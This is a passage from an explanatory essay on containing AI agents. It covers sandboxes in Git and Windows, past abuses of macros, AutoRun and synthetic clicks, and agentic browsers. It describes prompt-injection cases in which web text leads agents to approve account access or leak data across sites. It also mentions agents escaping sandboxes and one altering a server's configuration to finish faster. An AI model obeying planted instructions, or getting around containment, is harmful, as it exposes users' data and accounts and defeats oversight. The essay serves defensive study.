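Changes to these files can be missed in review. Git's usual comparison of old and new files leaves out hooks, according to Docker. Visual Studio Code lists an agent's pending edits, but according to its guide, the list leaves out changes made by commands. Ana could check both and still miss a new hook created by a command.

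Vendors have made different decisions about how much of Git's folder a sandboxed agent can change by default:

| Product | What the agent can change in Git's folder |
|---|---|
| Docker's sandbox | Everything, including hooks |
| Copilot, command line | Everything in the folder |
| Claude Code | Most of it, but not hooks or Git's configuration |
| Zed | Nothing |

Git records changes by writing to this folder, so under Zed's rule the agent can't record changes unless the user gives it more access. Claude Code's rule seems the best compromise of the four because it allows routine work and protects the files most likely to run code, though it depends on Anthropic having identified those files correctly.

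Docker's comparison with a pull request is sensible but assumes a little too much care from the user. A stranger's pull request normally stays separate from the project until somebody accepts it. The agent's changes are already in Ana's working folder, and she might build the project before remembering to read them. Docker can have the agent work on a separate *branch* (a parallel version of the project in Git), but it describes this as a convenience and not a security boundary, since the agent can still reach the whole repository.

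Ana can reduce the risk by running the tests inside the sandbox too. But when she wants to use the program she has been building, it has to run with real permissions, and a person or another program has to decide that it is safe enough.

### Containment in Windows

Developers of coding agents have mostly had to assemble sandboxes from whatever each operating system provides. Microsoft is now building a common system into Windows. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), published on 2 June, introduced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer states which files and network destinations an agent needs, and Windows enforces those limits through MXC. Copilot's command-line version already used MXC.

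Microsoft described several degrees of separation between an agent and its user:

| Form of containment | What separates the agent from Ana | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Limits on files and network access within her own environment | Early preview due shortly |
| Session isolation | A separate user account and desktop session | Early preview due shortly |
| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine, with hardware helping to enforce the boundary | Planned |
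| Windows 365 for Agents | A separate computer in the cloud | Available |

Process isolation is the closest to the sandboxes described above. It starts quickly and suits coding, where an agent runs many short commands. Micro-VMs are for riskier work. Microsoft is developing them because research has shown AI models getting better at escaping from sandboxes, and a virtual machine is a stronger barrier.

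Session isolation changes the access check itself by giving the agent its own account, and therefore its own row in the access matrix. When the agent tries to read Ana's passwords, Windows can check (Ana's agent, passwords, read) instead of (Ana, passwords, read), and the two checks can give different results. The agent's name also appears in the record of the request. The agent's account is much like the second principal that Saltzer and Schroeder suggested for preventing accidents, with a program acting as that principal.

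A separate session also has its own clipboard and input devices, so the agent can't easily interfere with what Ana is doing on screen. Microsoft planned to support only sessions without an interactive desktop in its first release, so an agent that operates ordinary programs through their windows couldn't run in one.

By October 2026, MXC was generally available. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says that the rules stay outside the agent's control, so neither the agent nor code it generates can grant itself more access. Copilot's approval settings lacked this protection in 2025. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that management controls through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers, would arrive "soon".

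It is too early to know how reliable MXC is. During the preview, Microsoft warned that the underlying sandboxes would change, and *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes on the project, quotes Microsoft's advice not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. General availability suggests that Microsoft now has more confidence in the system, but Copilot's sandbox requires specific recent Windows 11 updates. On versions that can't block a chosen folder, GitHub makes the command fail rather than run with weaker protection.

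Microsoft's October announcement illustrates MXC with an agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the website's files and read the configuration of the server that runs the site, but it may not change that configuration. Without this limit, the agent might try to finish faster by altering the server, which could break the live site. MXC is meant to block that change even if the model evaluates it as reasonable. The agent can still make a mistake in the website's files, and the live server will run those files once somebody publishes them.

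## Earlier cases: macros, AutoRun and software that clicks "Allow"

Long before AI agents, software that ran code or answered prompts in users' names caused trouble in office documents, on USB drives, and in Mac programs and Android apps. In each case, the designers had treated an ordinary action, such as opening a file or clicking a button, as stronger evidence of what the user wanted than it was. Vendors took years to correct this, partly because every correction broke something that people had good reasons to use.

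### Office macros

A *macro* is a small program stored inside a document. Companies use macros to adapt Microsoft Office to the way they work. Ducklin (2022), in *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*, gives the example of a macro that stops people from accidentally printing confidential documents.

Office let a macro in a document run as soon as somebody opened the document, even if they only wanted to read it. A macro could do much the same things as an ordinary program, so a stranger's document could use the permissions of whoever opened it.

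Until the mid-1990s, people believed they could catch a computer virus only by running a program. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) describes how document viruses changed that belief. The researcher Joel McNamara wrote one in 1994 but did not release it. The following year an unknown author released another, called Concept, which did no damage but reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections by late 1997. In 1999 the Melissa virus emailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's contact list, and the traffic brought some networks to a halt.

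Microsoft's main response was to warn people. Dormann (2016) compared the warnings in successive versions of Office in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, written for CERT/CC, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The last row of the table adds Microsoft's later change.

| Version of Office | What the user saw | What the user could easily do |
|---|---|---|
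| 97 | A clear warning that macros could do harm | Open the document with or without macros, or not at all |
| 2000 to 2003 | A less informative warning | Click "OK", which left macros off |
| 2007 | A vague warning bar, with the risk explained one click away | Leave macros off, or turn them on beside the explanation |
| 2010 and 2013 | A bar that did not explain the risk | Click "Enable Content", which ran the macros |
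| From 2022, for files from the internet | A notice that Microsoft had blocked the macros | Click "Learn More" |

Dormann thought the 2007 design was reasonable but the 2010 design was a step backwards, because its only obvious button was the dangerous one. In Office 2010, users could still find an explanation of the risk by clicking on part of the warning's text, but Dormann only discovered this when he had almost finished writing about the subject.

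Better wording might not have helped much, since Melissa spread despite the clear warning in Office 97. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* acknowledges that most users dismissed the older warnings to get to the document and do their work. The company considered this acceptable for low-risk documents from inside an organisation, but not for documents from the internet.

Macro viruses became rare in the 2000s, but criminals returned to macros in the early 2010s. They no longer needed a flaw in Office, because the document itself could ask the victim to click the button that enabled macros. It might be disguised as an invoice or a court summons. According to Check Point, tens of thousands of people complied. Its researchers jokingly called the method "CVE-0", a vulnerability that nobody could patch. A project they began in 2015 found hundreds of thousands of malicious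 documents. Check Point sells protection against such files, but Microsoft's own account of how users treated warnings is consistent with its findings.

In 2016 Microsoft let administrators block macros in files from the internet, first in Office 2016 and then in Office 2013 (Microsoft, 2016). This suited large organisations, where very few people may need macros. Dormann imagined a company of 10,000 people in which only ten, all in finance, needed them. Under the principle of least privilege, the other 9,990 should not be able to run any. But the setting did not protect people who had no administrator. Check Point gave the example of a 17-year-old with a free antivirus program and no security policy.

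Microsoft announced in February 2022 that it would block these macros for everyone by default. The block relies on the *Mark of the Web*, a label that Windows attaches to files from untrusted sources, including browser downloads and email attachments. Office doesn't run macros in labelled files or offer a button to enable them, so a reader in a hurry can't override the block with one click. Somebody who still wants to run a macro has to leave the document and remove the label from the file.

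Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists exceptions to the block. Macros still run if the file is in a folder that the user or an administrator has marked as trusted, or if they carry the digital signature of a publisher the organisation trusts. They also run in any document where the user clicked "Enable Content" before the change. That last exception means people don't have to approve familiar files again, but it also keeps any approvals they gave carelessly.

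Microsoft began rolling out the change to users of preview versions in April 2022. The Hacker News (2022) reported that Microsoft withdrew it in early July "based on feedback received". Microsoft said the withdrawal was temporary while it made the block easier to use, and resumed the rollout on 27 July. Businesses on the slowest update schedule got the block in January 2023, and Microsoft's project-planning program got it only in August 2024. The block applies only to Office on Windows.

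The withdrawal gives some idea of how disruptive blocking macros can be. Ducklin (2022), in *That didn't last! Microsoft turns off the Office security*, concluded that many companies relied on macros from potentially risky sources and weren't ready to change how they worked. Microsoft tells organisations to find out which departments use macros and to ask outside suppliers to sign theirs. That can be a lot of work when the person who wrote a macro years ago has since left. Ducklin also recalls that security companies had long asked Microsoft to ship Office with macros turned off or left out. Microsoft replied that reviewers judge a product by what it does when first installed, so the change would help competitors.

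Attackers can still try to guide someone through removing the label. Ducklin expected criminals to write instructions for this, as they had for the old button. Check Point was more hopeful, because many of the criminals who sent these documents were unskilled and had small budgets, and some would give up if the method became more expensive. A person following longer instructions also has more chances to become suspicious that an invoice requires them.

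### Windows AutoRun

AutoRun was a Windows feature that could start a program when somebody inserted a disc. Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) describes its purpose as providing "a software response to hardware actions that a user starts". If Ana inserted a disc that came with a new printer, she probably wanted to install the printer's software. But the disc's maker, not Ana, chose which program Windows would start, by naming it in a small file on the disc.

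This was a fair guess about a disc from a software company, which nobody could alter after it left the factory. But any computer can write to a USB drive, and people use these drives to move their own files between machines. The Conficker worm copied itself onto them and used AutoRun to start on the next machine. Older versions of Windows ran such code without asking first, according to The Register's *Microsoft finally says adios to Autorun* (2011). Windows also had a menu called AutoPlay, where users could choose what to do with a disc or drive, but malicious software could add a misleading option to it.

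Microsoft announced in April 2009 that Windows 7 would no longer offer AutoRun for USB drives but would keep it for CDs and DVDs. Microsoft's *Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape* (2009) explains that malicious software generally doesn't spread through discs it can't write to, and presents the change as a new balance between security and usability. The distinction is imperfect because Windows relies on each device to report its type, and some USB drives report that they are CD drives.

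Most people were still using older versions of Windows, and the change reached them slowly. Microsoft's *Autorun*, a collection of the company's posts on the subject, shows that Microsoft released an optional update for those versions in August 2009 and sent it out automatically in February 2011. By then Adam Shostack, a program manager there, had been studying how Windows computers became infected, and the share of infected machines with malware that used AutoRun had stood out.

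Infections by this kind of malware fell from a peak of about 1.8 million in June 2010 to little more than 400,000 in May 2011, according to Microsoft figures reported by The Register (2011). This comparison somewhat overstates the update's effect, since it starts from the worst month, eight months before the update came out. But Microsoft also saw a drop almost immediately after the release, which is harder to explain without the update.

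The change caused little inconvenience. When companies delivered software on USB drives, their customers no longer saw a message offering to install it and had to find and start the installer themselves. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* notes that Microsoft also published a tool to restore the old behaviour for anyone who needed it.

AutoRun was easier to fix than macros because the people who wanted the feature and the people it endangered could both manage without it. The fix also didn't depend on anyone reading a warning. Millions of infections occurred during the almost 18 months when the update was optional, so the fix probably worked because it changed the default for people who took no action.

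### Clicks on "Allow" in macOS

macOS shows an alert when a program tries to do certain sensitive things, such as read the user's contacts or take passwords from the *keychain*, where Apple stores them. Apple intended these alerts to be a trusted path that only the user could answer, so a click on "Allow" counted as a person's decision. But macOS also let programs generate clicks, which security researchers call *synthetic clicks*.

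Malicious software had been taking advantage of this for years. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, collected examples in Objective-See's *Synthetic Reality* (2018). Genieo, an advertising program, clicked "Allow" on an alert meant to stop software from adding browser extensions by itself. In 2011, DevilRobber got past the alert that protects the keychain. In both cases the alert appeared as designed, but software answered it instead of the user.

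Apple responded by making macOS ignore synthetic clicks on some alerts unless the user had given the sending program a permission called *assistive access*. In 2017 Wardle found a way around this. The protected alerts still accepted clicks from the operating system, and he showed that an ordinary program could cause the operating system to produce one. This made macOS a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. Apple fixed the flaw after he reported it.

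In August 2018 Wardle described further problems on fully updated Macs. Apple had left several alerts unprotected, including those for the user's location, contacts and calendar, so a program could trigger an alert and answer it. While testing Apple's earlier fix, he had also found by accident that a program could approve loading a *kernel extension*, an add-on that runs in the core of the operating system. Apple had introduced that approval so that even a program with administrator rights would need a person's consent. A user might notice an alert being dismissed, but Wardle showed that malware could avoid being seen.

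In 2018, Apple released macOS Mojave, which ignores synthetic clicks everywhere unless the user has given the program permission to make them. Apple's developers no longer had to identify every alert that needed protection, which they had failed to do at least once.

Apple also had to make exceptions to the new rule, so it kept a list of existing applications that could continue to use protected functions. In 2019 Wardle found that macOS did not properly check whether somebody had altered those applications. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Can Bypass macOS Security Features With Synthetic Clicks* (2019) reports that an attacker already running software on the Mac could use a modified copy of an approved application, even if the victim had not installed that application. Wardle reported the flaw to Apple about a week before he made it public, and Apple confirmed that it had received his report.

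Wardle told SecurityWeek that Apple's fixes were often incomplete. He had co-founded a company whose product could detect these clicks, so he had an interest in the subject, but by then he had demonstrated problems three years in a row. Before Mojave, Apple had protected only certain alerts, and even those alerts accepted clicks from the operating system itself. Mojave blocked such clicks more generally but still let through those from a list of approved programs.

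Apple could not simply remove synthetic clicks. According to The Hacker News's report on the 2019 flaw, macOS includes them so that disabled people have other ways to use the computer. Someone who can't hold a mouse may choose "Allow" by speaking or using a switch, and software then produces the click, but the decision is still that person's. If macOS rejected every synthetic click on its security alerts, these users couldn't answer the alerts without another person's help.

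Wardle expected the Mojave rule to break many legitimate applications, but he still thought Apple was right to adopt it. The rule requires the user to grant an accessibility tool permission once. After that, macOS accepts the tool's clicks but can't check whether the user wanted a particular one.

### Accessibility services on Android

Android gives accessibility tools a more powerful interface, the AccessibilityService API. An app that uses it can run in the background, read the screen and operate other apps for the user. Screen readers need these abilities to describe a page to someone who can't see it, and other tools use them to let people control a phone by voice, switch or Braille device. Google's designers assumed that a person who turned on such a service wanted this kind of help.

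Criminals found that they could persuade people to turn on accessibility access for other reasons. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) reports that malicious apps with this access can record what the user types, place a false login screen over a real banking app, start money transfers and give themselves further permissions. They can also stop the user from uninstalling them. Android's limits on reading another app's files are little protection against an app that can see the screen and tap on it.

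Many harmless apps used the same interface for purposes unrelated to disability, including the password manager LastPass and Tasker, which automates routine jobs on a phone. In 2017 Google emailed the developers of many such apps to tell them that they would have to make changes, as Android Central reported in *Apps using Accessibility Services improperly could be removed from the Play Store*. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* says that Google backed down after developers objected strongly, and that Android later gained other ways to provide many of the same features.

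Google tried again in 2021 with a milder rule. *Use of the AccessibilityService API* lets developers label an app as an accessibility tool only if its main purpose is to support people with disabilities. Other apps in the Play store may still use the interface, but since November of that year their developers have had to declare why they need it. They must also tell users what data the app collects through it and get users' consent.

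These rules don't stop a criminal who lies to users or distributes an app outside the Play store, so Google has also added restrictions to Android itself. The Hacker News lists several, including a block on accessibility access for apps from outside the store. App developers can mark parts of a screen as sensitive so that potentially malicious apps can't read or tap them. Android also stops users from turning on accessibility access during a phone call with somebody who isn't in their contacts. This last restriction is unusual because it overrides a tap by the actual user. Google has evidently concluded that the tap may reflect the caller's wishes when a stranger is telling the user what to press.

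The strictest limit came with Android 17, which lets only verified accessibility tools use the interface when Advanced Protection is on. Google designed this optional mode for people at higher risk, such as journalists and elected officials, and for anyone else who wants more security. Lee (2026), a product manager at Google, announced the limit on 1 October in *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* and called the abuse of accessibility services a primary route for fraud and scams.

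In Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*, a reporter tried the restriction in a test version and found that an app that displays floating notifications could not get the access it needed. Android also withdraws the permission from apps that already have it. Automation tools, some home-screen replacements and apps that customise the phone's appearance lose features as a result. People who don't turn on Advanced Protection can keep using these apps as before, but they remain exposed to more of the risk.

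At first, users had to accept nearly all of Advanced Protection's restrictions or none. Keverenge (2026), in *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection and pause it*, explains that anyone who wanted to install one app from outside the Play store had to turn the whole mode off and remember to turn it on again. Since 1 December 2026, users can pause it for three hours. It then restarts automatically, even if a scammer persuaded the user to pause it. The same update also prevents users from opening Android's developer settings during a call, which a caller might ask them to do, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android's strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout*.

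### How AI agents differ

The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | What designers took as a person's choice | What software did instead | Vendor's main restriction | Legitimate use affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | Opening a document to read it | Ran a stranger's code | Office blocks macros in files from the internet | Businesses must sign or move the macros they rely on |
| AutoRun | Inserting a disc to use what was on it | Spread worms on USB drives | Windows ignores AutoRun on USB drives | Users must start installers themselves |
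| macOS alerts | Clicking "Allow" | Clicked "Allow" itself | macOS ignores synthetic clicks without permission | Accessibility and automation tools need permission, and some apps break |
| Android accessibility | Turning on help with using the phone | Read the screen and operated other apps | Android limits which apps get access, and when | Automation and customisation apps can lose features |

AI agents are harder to restrict than most of this software because users want them to act on their behalf. Nobody wanted Conficker, so Microsoft could simply stop it from starting. But if Ana asks an agent to fill in a form on her computer, a rule against synthetic clicks would stop it from doing what she asked. People who rely on accessibility tools have long needed programs to click for them, so Apple and Google let users approve a whole program. That works as long as the program does what its user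 tells it to.

That condition is less certain with an agent, because its actions are not fixed in advance. A macro can be malicious, but its code is in the document, so a company can examine and sign it. The signature then shows that nobody has changed the code. A developer can sign an agent's software too, but what the agent does also depends on Ana's request and on whatever it reads while carrying out that request, so the same signed program could shorten her report one day and send it to a stranger the next.

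Google's rules for the Play store now make this distinction explicitly. Apps may use the accessibility interface for automation if they follow a script written by a person, in which a given event always triggers the same action. They may not use it to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". According to Google's *Preview* of the policy, which took effect on 28 January 2026, the reasons are that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge or consent.

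The rule exempts verified accessibility tools, which may act autonomously if this serves their main purpose of helping people with disabilities. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it would help some people who have difficulty using their hands. This distinction is hard to justify to somebody who finds the general assistant more useful than the specialised tool, but easier to justify as a way to limit how many apps have this much power, which Google has reason to want given its experience with malware. The rule covers only this interface, so it doesn't determine what phone agents that tap for the user may do by other means.

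Microsoft's solution for macros is also hard to apply to agents. Office can block a macro because it is separate from the rest of the document, so Ana can still read a stranger's invoice safely. If she asks an agent to deal with the invoice, a prompt injection could be in the same sentences the agent has to read.

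## Browsers built for one person looking at one page

Modern browsers make it fairly safe to open web pages written by strangers. Most pages contain *scripts*, small programs that run when the page loads, and the browser limits what each script can reach. It doesn't limit the user in this way, so the user can read anything on the screen and type it anywhere else. An agent in the browser can do much of what the user can, but text written by a stranger can change what the agent does next.

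### The same-origin policy

Suppose Ana is logged in to her bank in one tab and a furniture shop in another. Her browser has to keep the two sites apart, because the operating system treats the browser as a single program that is allowed to display both.

It uses the *same-origin policy*, which stops scripts from one website reading data that belongs to another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a page *w* as

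o(*w*) = (scheme, host, port).

A script in one page can read data from another page only when both have the same origin, meaning the same scheme, host and port. The scheme is usually http or its encrypted version, https. The host is the site's name, and the port is a number that identifies a service on the site's server. Two pages of the same shop normally share an origin. The shop and the bank have different hosts, so a script in the shop's page can't read Ana's balance from the bank's page. The rule also covers an *iframe*, a page embedded in another page, so an advertisement loaded in an iframe from another origin can't read the email displayed around it.

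The policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. Franziska Roesner, a professor there, says that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a user to attack, but that people can now visit almost any site safely.

The policy has never applied to Ana herself. She can read her account number in one tab and type it into another, and Wang and colleagues don't count this as a violation because she knowingly chooses to transfer it. Browser designers could allow this because people copy data slowly and are fairly suspicious. Scammers do persuade people to copy things they shouldn't, but they have to deceive each person separately.

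### User gestures

Browsers also reserve some features for moments when a person seems to be using the page. Early websites opened so many pop-up windows that browsers began to block any pop-up the user hadn't prompted. Ahmed and Medley write in *Making user activation consistent across APIs* that browsers now control features such as pop-ups and full-screen display through *user activation*, a record of whether the user is interacting with the page or has done so since it loaded. Many people call this a "user gesture", although some gestures, such as swipes, don't count.

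Some browser features need a recent user interaction. MDN's *Transient activation* explains that the permission this interaction grants expires after a short time and that opening a window can use it up, so a page can't open many pop-ups from one click. Other features need only one interaction since the page loaded. MDN's *Sticky activation* explains that moving the mouse isn't enough for these features, because people do that without meaning anything by it. WebKit's *The User Activation API* explains that an iframe from another site needs its own click.

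A script can't meet these requirements by generating a click itself. The web standard, as quoted in a bug report by Nguyen (2023), in *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*, accepts only certain key presses and pointer events, and only if the browser has marked them as trusted. "Trusted" means that the event didn't come from a script in the page, but it doesn't show what the user wanted. The blog text/plain (2020) warns that a malicious site can ask for an innocent-looking key press and use it to confirm a transaction on another site.

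An agent usually operates the browser from outside the page, as a person does, so its clicks can pass this test. macOS alerts once had the same weakness.

Many online services show a consent screen when another company wants access to a user's account, and they treat a click on the approval button as the account holder's decision. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In all 73 runs without a defence, text on a web page led the agents to approve access that the user had never asked for, or to register an outside address to receive the account's data. The test service didn't ask for a password again before granting access, and a service that did would be harder to fool. Even when Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks succeeded. When the service compared each request with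 what the user's task had authorised, it rejected all 70 unauthorised requests.

### The agent as a link between sites

An *agentic browser* is a browser with an AI agent built in or added as an extension. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues describe a typical task in which a user asks the agent to summarise a news article in one tab and email the summary from Gmail in another. The agent has to read one site and act on a second. Agents do this routinely, whereas most earlier browser extensions worked within one site at a time.

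| What happens | What moves the data | Does the same-origin policy stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A script in the shop's page tries to read Ana's bank balance | A script | yes |
| Ana reads her balance and types a budget into the shop's form | Ana | no |
| Ana's agent reads her balance and types a budget into the shop's form | The agent | no |

The browser treats the agent as it treats Ana because no script has read another site's data. But the agent might follow an instruction in a product review to send the shop her bank balance, which Ana wouldn't do. The same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*).

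*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits (January 2026), divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four *trust zones*, areas that should exchange data only in controlled ways. The zones are the agent's chat, including its working history; the servers of outside companies, mainly the one that runs the AI model; the websites the user visits, each a zone of its own; and the wider internet, including pages that attackers control. It also lists four ways data can leak between zones.

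| Movement of data | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| From the internet into the chat | The agent reads a stranger's document | It repeats false information or follows planted instructions |
| From a website into the chat | The agent reads Ana's bank page | The company that runs the model receives her data |
| From the chat into a website | The agent logs Ana in to a site | She may be using a stranger's account without knowing it |
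| From the chat out to the internet | The agent opens a web address that contains something from the chat | Whoever controls the address receives it |

Some of these movements are harmless alone and necessary for useful work, such as reading a bank statement to summarise it. The serious thefts combine several of them. An attacker must get instructions into the chat, have the agent fetch private data, and have it send that data out. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several agentic browsers but didn't name them because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Readers therefore can't tell which products were affected or whether the vendors have fixed them.

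### Seven browsers tested in early 2026

Roesner and Kohlbrenner named the products they tested. In late January and early February 2026, they tried seven agentic browsers on a Mac, using websites they had built for the tests.

The questions fell into three groups. The first covered what an agent read, including iframes, other tabs, hidden text and pages personalised for a logged-in user. The second covered whether it could read what the user had typed and whether it would act on a page, either at the user's request or because of instructions on the page. The third covered what it retained from one tab to the next.

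| Browser and agent | Reads iframes from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | yes | no | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | yes |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no |
| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no |
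| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |

None of these designs followed the same-origin policy for iframes. Each agent either read iframes from every site or ignored them all, even those from the same site as the main page. Edge's agent read several tabs freely but seemed unable to detect iframes. Firefox was the most restrictive, passing its agent the text of the main page only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. Every agent could read pages as they appeared to the logged-in user.

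The four products in the top half of the table met the preconditions for one site to steal data from another site or take actions on it if a prompt injection succeeded. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out such a theft on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. In one version, a page obtained content from another site embedded in it, and in the other, an embedded page obtained content from the page around it. The second version is more worrying for ordinary users because many sensitive sites don't allow others to embed them, but plenty of sites embed advertisements.

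The agents in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused the simple instructions that the researchers placed on pages. The researchers weren't trying to write sophisticated ones, so these refusals are weak evidence of safety. The researchers also couldn't always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or had declined to do it. The difference matters because a model that declines to reveal something might reveal it next time, whereas no instruction can make Firefox's agent reveal the contents of an iframe if the browser never gives the agent those contents.

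Comet's memory caused a problem even without prompt injection. Test pages named different animals that a fictional Alice liked, and Comet later combined the answers from several sites. If Ana had once visited a fake bank site, an agent with this kind of memory might give her that site's phone number when she asked for her bank's.

Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, OpenAI because it didn't include a full prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. David Kohlbrenner concluded that browser agents "aren't ready for the public". In the study's FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome, which could run its own scripts in any page because Anthropic built it as a browser extension. Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the study, and Edge was among the safer products,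 but largely because its agent couldn't act on pages at all.

### Separating sites inside the agent

If an agent can move data between sites, browsers could apply the same-origin policy to it too. Trail of Bits proposed a strict version in which the browser keeps a list of every site whose content has entered the chat.

| Sites on the list | Where the agent may send requests |
|---|---|
| None | Anywhere |
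| One | Only to that site |
| More than one | Nowhere |

The rule in the last row is so strict because nobody can tell which site's text influenced the model. It would stop most of the thefts described above, but it would also stop Ana's agent from comparing prices, because the agent couldn't open one shop's page after reading another's.

Wang and colleagues preferred to ask the user. They count it as a violation when an agent carries data from one site to another without the user's authorisation. The violation is *passive* if it happens by accident and *proactive* if an attacker caused it by planting instructions on the page that receives the data.

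SOPBench measures both with a set of mostly artificial web pages. It pairs ten kinds of site that hold private data, such as banks and pharmacies, with five where a leak could do harm, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In the main test, an agent first did a task with private data on one site, then an ordinary task on another site that contained a planted request for the data. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the requested data.

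All five browsers tested committed violations. In the three open-source browsers, the violation rate under handwritten attacks ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on the model and the pair of sites. ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Tests of Claude Code suggest that newer models may do better, but those tests didn't involve browsers.

Accidental leaks depended heavily on page layout. When a page from one site contained an iframe from another, and the user asked for a summary of everything in a text box on the page, the agent in the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the iframe's data every time. It never leaked data when it visited the two sites separately and nobody had planted any text.

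The proposed defence, SOPGuard, labels whatever the agent reads with the site it came from. Text that the agent writes from several pieces of data gets all their labels. If the agent is about to write text into a page and any of the text's labels differs from that page's site, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user.

Suppose Ana's agent reads her balance at the bank and the price of a sofa at the shop, works out what she can afford, and is about to type that figure into the shop's message box. The figure appears on neither page, but its labels are {bank, shop}. Because the bank label doesn't match the shop's site, SOPGuard prompts Ana before the agent writes anything.

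The difficult part is knowing which data the agent used. Labelling every new text with every site visited would be safe but would produce many unnecessary prompts. SOPGuard instead has the model identify the earlier data it drew on. Wang and colleagues scored the answers by dividing the number of labels shared by the predicted and correct sets by the number of labels in either set, so a perfect answer scores 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 scored at least 0.955 with up to ten sites. Those scores are impressive, but the protection depends partly on the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead.

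SOPGuard reduced violations on SOPBench to zero. On four sets of ordinary tasks, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the agent's scores, but tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. With GPT-5.4, for example, the score on one standard set of web tasks fell from 32.8% to 32.4%. These figures don't account for the time users spend answering prompts or the risk of approval fatigue.

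### Tasks that need more than one site

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that restoring the same-origin policy is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect users. They built 28 linked artificial websites and wrote 56 ordinary tasks for them, 22 of which required moving information between sites.

One harmless task was a price check, in which the agent had to look up a discounted speaker on a second site. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, making 33 requests in total. The user had asked for exactly this comparison, so she learned nothing new from the prompts.

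The policy can also miss leaks within a single site. In another test, a malicious direct message led the agent to publish a user's private recovery email address on her public profile. The address and the profile were on the same social network, so SOPGuard didn't ask for permission, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. *Prismata* (2026) describes a similar danger from product reviews. A trustworthy shop's page may include a review that contains a stranger's instructions, and the review has the same origin as the rest of the page. Scripts rarely raised this problem because a properly built site doesn't let reviewers add them to its pages, but it can hardly stop reviewers from writing instructions as ordinary text.

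Zverev and colleagues' system, SPIDES, therefore tracks parts of a page instead of whole sites. A website's operator marks which parts of a page it vouches for and who may read the private parts. SPIDES shows the agent placeholders in place of strangers' text and private data. The agent can ask to see the hidden content, but SPIDES then restricts what the agent can do for the rest of the task. For instance, once the agent has seen untrusted text, it needs the user's approval to click anything on a site where the user may have an account.

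The security tests were based on the worst-case assumption that an attacker controls the model's output whenever the model reads the attacker's text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SOPGuard, since many of the attacks involved harmful actions or leaks within one site, which it was not designed to stop. Agents using SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks.

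SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard in its normal form. The tests assumed a user who could always tell a safe request from a dangerous one, which Anthropic's professional testers could not always do.

SPIDES also requires website operators to label their pages and keep the labels correct. Zverev and colleagues compare this with the accessibility information that many sites already provide. A shop has some reason to label its reviews if agents bring it customers, but a site that labels nothing gets little benefit from the design. Minutes published by W3C (2025), the web's main standards body, record a related suggestion by John Wilander at a November 2025 session on agentic browsing. He said that agents may need an interface separate from the visual page, with data that carries information about its security context.

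Separating sites would still prevent a review in the furniture shop from reaching Ana's bank when her task doesn't involve the bank. But when her task involves both sites, a rule based only on origins can't distinguish the transfer she asked for from one that a stranger requested.

### What browser makers have shipped

Google tries to resolve this by linking the agent's access to the task. Parker (2025) announced the design, called Agent Origin Sets, on 8 December 2025 in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If Ana asks the agent to add a recipe's ingredients to her shopping basket, the recipe site belongs on the read-only list and the grocer's site on the other. Her bank's site would be on neither, so instructions planted in the recipe couldn't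 send the agent there.

A separate component decides which sites are relevant, and Google keeps web content away from it so that a malicious page can't influence the decision directly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner pointed out that Google hadn't made clear how the component judges relevance or how well it withstands manipulation. Google's first release was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome a few weeks after the announcement, its agent still read iframes from other sites.

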